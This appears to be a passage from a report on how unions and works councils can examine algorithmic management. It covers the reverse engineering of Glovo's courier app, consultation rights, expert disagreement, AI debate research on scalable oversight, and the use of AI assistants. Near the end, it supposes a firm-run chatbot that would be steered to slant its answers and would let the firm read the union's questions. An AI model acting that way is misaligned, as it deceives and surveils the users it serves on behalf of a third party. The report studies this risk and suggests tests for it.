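| Who pays | The employer, on agreed terms | The employer 80%, the committee 20% | The platform, if it is large enough |
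| Main gap | Software that is not AI, for which the council must show that it needs an expert | Systems already in use | Self-employed workers |

The invented courier firm could exploit each of these gaps. In Germany it could argue that a formula with four inputs is not AI. In France it could point out that the score has been in use for years. Under the directive, it has enough couriers, at 400, to be required to pay for an expert, but only if they were employees.

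The directive's right to an expert also covers only consultation. An official who received 45 files in reply to a driver's data request, as in the Uber study, would have no right to paid help in reading them. Wray wants governments to extend the right to such work.

There is little public evidence of how often representatives use these rights for AI, what the experts charge or what they find. The directive's right is too new to have a record, since only four countries met the December 2026 deadline. In Germany and France, only the employer and the council usually see an expert's opinion. A council may also find it hard to justify the fee without a known fault, even though it needs the expert to check for one.

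### Taking apart Glovo's courier app

One well-documented success came from Italy, where the investigators relied on none of these rights. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers examined the app that Foodinho's couriers use. They worked first at a group called Tracking Exposed and then at its successor, Reversing.works, and the European Trade Union Institute published their report. Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues (2023), in *Exercising workers rights in algorithmic management systems*, made three main claims:

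- The app tracked couriers outside working hours.
- It sent their locations and other personal data to companies that its documentation did not mention.
- It contained a score that did not match the "excellence score" Foodinho had described.

The researchers used reverse engineering (studying a finished product to work out what it does). EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* describes how they posed as a courier and ran the app on a modified version of Android, which let them watch what it did in the background. They also analysed the data leaving the phone. They did not need Foodinho's help or its source code.

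Getting the authorities to act took two attempts. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, rejected an informal warning in 2022 because the data were too old, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Unlawful location monitoring of Glovo riders*. In 2023 Reversing.works sent new evidence in a technical report that the authority could check quickly. The authority's decision, *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024*, records that it received a report about the app on 7 July 2023. Inspectors were at Foodinho's offices on 26 July.

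The inspectors confirmed that the app sent couriers' email addresses and phone numbers to Braze, a company that handles messages to them. Foodinho told the inspectors that Google Maps, which is part of the app, collected couriers' positions even between shifts. Foodinho said its systems received this information but that the company did not use it. After the authority imposed the €5 million fine, Foodinho said it would not contest the corrective measures and would pay a reduced amount, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*.

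The evidence that the hidden score mattered is weaker. The company declined to comment when a journalist asked about it for AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*. Staff first told the inspectors that they did not know what the app's "rating" meant. Foodinho later said that it was left over from an old version of the app, that nobody had used it since 2021, and that every courier had the same value, 4.5. The inspectors saw 4.5 when they queried the system.

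A score that is the same for every courier cannot be used to rank them. But the company's database also held a different rating, calculated from customer feedback. Foodinho said it used this rating only in other countries, although the system generated it for couriers in Italy too. The researchers had found an undisclosed score, but the inspection record does not show that it affected anyone's work. Analysing an app can show what data leave the phone, but not what the company's servers do with them.

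The inspectors could ask about the servers, and they learned two things that would have been useful to the unions in Palermo and Turin. First, Foodinho admitted that bugs had closed the app during facial recognition checks, that its system had counted these crashes as failed attempts, and that it might have blocked couriers without justification as a result. It suspended the checks in July 2022. The Palermo unions had argued about how many failed attempts each city allowed, but they apparently did not know that bugs in the app had caused some of the failures.

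The other discovery was that the weights differed between cities and that Foodinho stretched each input to fill the whole scale from 0 to 5. If customer ratings in a city run from 4 to 5, a courier rated 4.2 gets 1 and one rated 4.8 gets 4, so a gap of 0.6 becomes 3. In Florence, where customer rating had a weight of 33 per cent, this would widen the difference between the two couriers' final scores from 0.2 points to about 1. A union that knew only the weight would have badly underestimated the effect of a few bad reviews.

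EDRi warns that reverse engineering is expensive and calls for legal protection for people who do it. Reverse engineering can also reveal only some kinds of harm. At the invented courier firm, an analyst could compare a phone's actual location with the one the app sent. This might well expose the fault that marks 12 couriers absent, but it would not show how often carers book late.

### Consultation before and after the decision

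Even a good expert has little influence if the employer has already bought the software. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, studied call centres in the UK, where workers have no AI-specific law to rely on. They surveyed more than 700 workers in November 2025 and interviewed union representatives from eight call centres.

They found that 81.3 per cent of agents in telecoms and finance were under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis, software that rates the emotional tone of a conversation. Supervisors used to listen to a sample of calls, but the software can analyse all of them. Representatives said the resulting scores could change the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40 per cent.

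Some workers' scores had dropped without explanation. Managers and developers typically assured them that the software analysed only the technical content of calls, but many representatives suspected that it also reacted to tone or accent and could disadvantage neurodivergent workers. Pannini and Benassi did not test the software, so these suspicions may be wrong. A union with access to the software could have people with different accents read the same script several times and compare the scores. Asking a manager may not settle the question, since many seemed to understand only partly how the scores worked.

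In many of the call centres, management consulted representatives only after deciding to adopt the software. Employers elsewhere may consult workers less than they claim. TUAC, which represents unions at the OECD, notes in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* that 63 per cent of firms in an OECD survey said they consulted workers, but that they mostly consulted managers.

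Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence. They want collective bargaining to cover whether an employer introduces a system and how it is designed. At one German telecoms company, works council agreements require managers to consult the council before buying new technology and to set out their digital plans for the next two years. French committees representing workers can also go to court. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre suspended an employer's new AI tools until consultation was complete, because it considered the supposed pilot a first stage of deployment.

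The best evidence for early consultation comes from an experiment for the OECD. In Milanez's *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, workers, managers and works council members in three German manufacturing firms discussed a simulated algorithmic management system. The researchers altered the simulation in ways that affected productivity and job quality. The groups agreed on a design that they thought would keep the productivity gains and improve the jobs.

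Aloisi and De Stefano cite this experiment as showing that consultation preserved the gains, a slightly stronger claim than a finding about what the participants believed. The experiment's outcomes were productivity and job quality, not the ability to detect harm. It therefore supports involving workers in design but doesn't show that they would find a fault.

Early consultation also cannot reveal faults that show up only in a system's records. Before the courier firm switches on its score, the union can object to penalties for strikes and to the weight on high-demand hours, but it cannot discover the location fault because there are no records to check yet. A council therefore needs a right to return with its expert after a few months, when there are results to examine.

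### Guides, questions and training

Most representatives will have a written guide long before they have an expert. CCOO's *Guía para la intervención sindical en la gestión algorítmica* (2025) starts before any disclosure, with how to find out what software an employer uses. It suggests a "virtual tour" in which representatives list every digital system they encounter from the moment they arrive at work. It also lists signs to look for, such as automatic attendance reports, a new bonus scheme or schedules that change every week. A union that does this can ask a question about a particular system, which is harder for an employer to dismiss than a general question about algorithms.

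The guide then suggests checking whether the person in charge of a system can explain how it works. This is a good question for a lay person to ask because either answer is informative. If the manager cannot explain the score, the union learns that nobody at the meeting can defend it.

Another useful document is *Requerimiento legal para la petición de información sobre el uso laboral*, a template letter that Spanish works councils can use to put 11 questions to an employer. One is what percentage of automated decisions staff have overturned. If the dispatcher at the courier firm has approved the ranking every Monday for a year without changing it, the answer is zero, and the firm will find it harder to claim that a person makes the decision.

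Other questions in the letter are easier to evade. One is whether an audit has confirmed that the system is free of bias, and an employer can answer yes without revealing which groups the auditor compared. The 11 questions include no request for results by group or for permission to test the system. The courier union would do better to also ask how many carers and how many other couriers booked first last month.

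*Negotiating the Algorithm* (2025), a training manual from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), covers more demanding methods, including tools for recovering workers' data from apps. It acknowledges that none of this will be easy for unions busy defending their members' terms and conditions. Wray gives more basic advice that is probably useful to more people, which is that workers should take screenshots and archive messages from a platform because the platform may later delete them.

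German researchers have tried to build training into the consultation itself. Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* presents PROTIS-BIT, a project that offers works councils checklists, training and a "moderated specification dialogue". A specification sets out what a system has to do before anyone builds or buys it. A works council that helps to write one can add a requirement such as "a strike does not count as an absence" and later check whether the software meets it. The project tried out its methods in offices and factories. As with the other guides, there is little evidence yet on whether using these methods helps people detect more harm or raise fewer false alarms.

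### Judging between experts who disagree

If the union hires an expert, the employer will probably have one too, and the two may disagree. Suppose the courier firm's expert calls the score acceptable because the impact ratio for women is 0.83, while the union's expert objects because the ratio for carers is 0.55. Both calculations are correct. Once the representatives have asked which groups each expert compared, they can decide for themselves whether the firm should be worried about carers.

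When experts disagree about facts, the listener needs other clues. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests looking at the experts' past record, what they stand to gain and whether other experts agree with them. He warns that agreement counts for much less if the others are only repeating what they heard. English civil courts can order opposing experts to meet and write down what they agree on, where they differ and why. A works council and an employer could ask their experts to do the same.

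AI safety researchers have studied a version of this problem because they expect that people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a language model debate a question about a story, with one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The judges had not read the story, but software showed them which of the debaters' quotations were genuine.

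Human judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48 to 76 per cent. Judges also did better with a debate than with a single model that argued for the wrong answer half the time. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, which is reassuring because skilled debaters might also be better at defending falsehoods.

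Later results are more mixed. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used only language models as judges but tried more kinds of question, including mathematics. Judges were again more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who had been told which side to take. Debate also clearly improved on the judges' unaided answers when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but it did not do so consistently on other tasks. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge claims about Covid-19, a subject on which they already had opinions. They were more accurate after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one, but the improvement was greatest among people who already held mainstream beliefs.

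A works council could also use checked quotations, by requiring each expert to cite a page, a record or a line of code for every claim. The rest of the set-up is harder to copy. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the whole story, but an employer's expert may have the complete booking log while the union's expert has only a written description. Their judges also knew that one of the two answers was right, which a works council may not be able to assume. At the courier firm, both experts could argue about carers and never notice the two couriers whose names the software cannot read.

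### AI assistants for representatives

An official who cannot get an expert can ask an AI assistant, which may be nearly as good for some tasks. The Turin judge found an omission in Foodinho's notice by comparing it with the company's website, and a current model could make that comparison in seconds. It could also draft a data request, suggest which inputs to change in a sandbox, or work out whether a gap between two groups is larger than chance would explain.

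Research on representatives who use assistants this way is scarce, and the closest large experiment is medical. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. The language models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases, but people who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than a control group who used whatever sources they liked.

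The people often left out important details and did not always adopt the model's correct suggestions. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details. Officials can avoid part of the problem by giving the assistant the whole document instead of describing it. But an official who doesn't know that the definition of a missed shift matters may leave it out, and may not recognise its importance when it appears in the assistant's response.

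Assistants may also raise too many false alarms. Suppose a company's description contains 50 rules, two of them harmful, and an assistant flags 90 per cent of harmful rules and 20 per cent of harmless ones. It will produce about 11 warnings, of which about two will be real. An official should ask the assistant to quote the rule behind each warning and name the group that would suffer, and then ask members of that group whether the rule affects them.

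Asking a second assistant whether a score is fair is only a limited check, because it may make the same mistake as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time.

The risk is greater if the assistant comes from the organisation under review. The courier firm might offer the union a chatbot that answers questions about the score. The firm would choose which documents the chatbot draws on, and could instruct it to mention deliveries before it mentions high-demand hours. The firm could also read the union's questions and learn, before negotiations began, what the union suspected. A lay board member at an AI company would face a similar problem if they used the company's model to summarise an outside evaluation of that model.

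Representatives can test an assistant before relying on it. They could take a copy of the firm's description, add a rule that puts couriers over 60 last, and see whether the assistant objects. They should also give it a description with nothing wrong, to see whether it objects anyway. To check for favouritism, they could submit the firm's real description several times under the firm's name and several times under a competitor's, and compare the answers.
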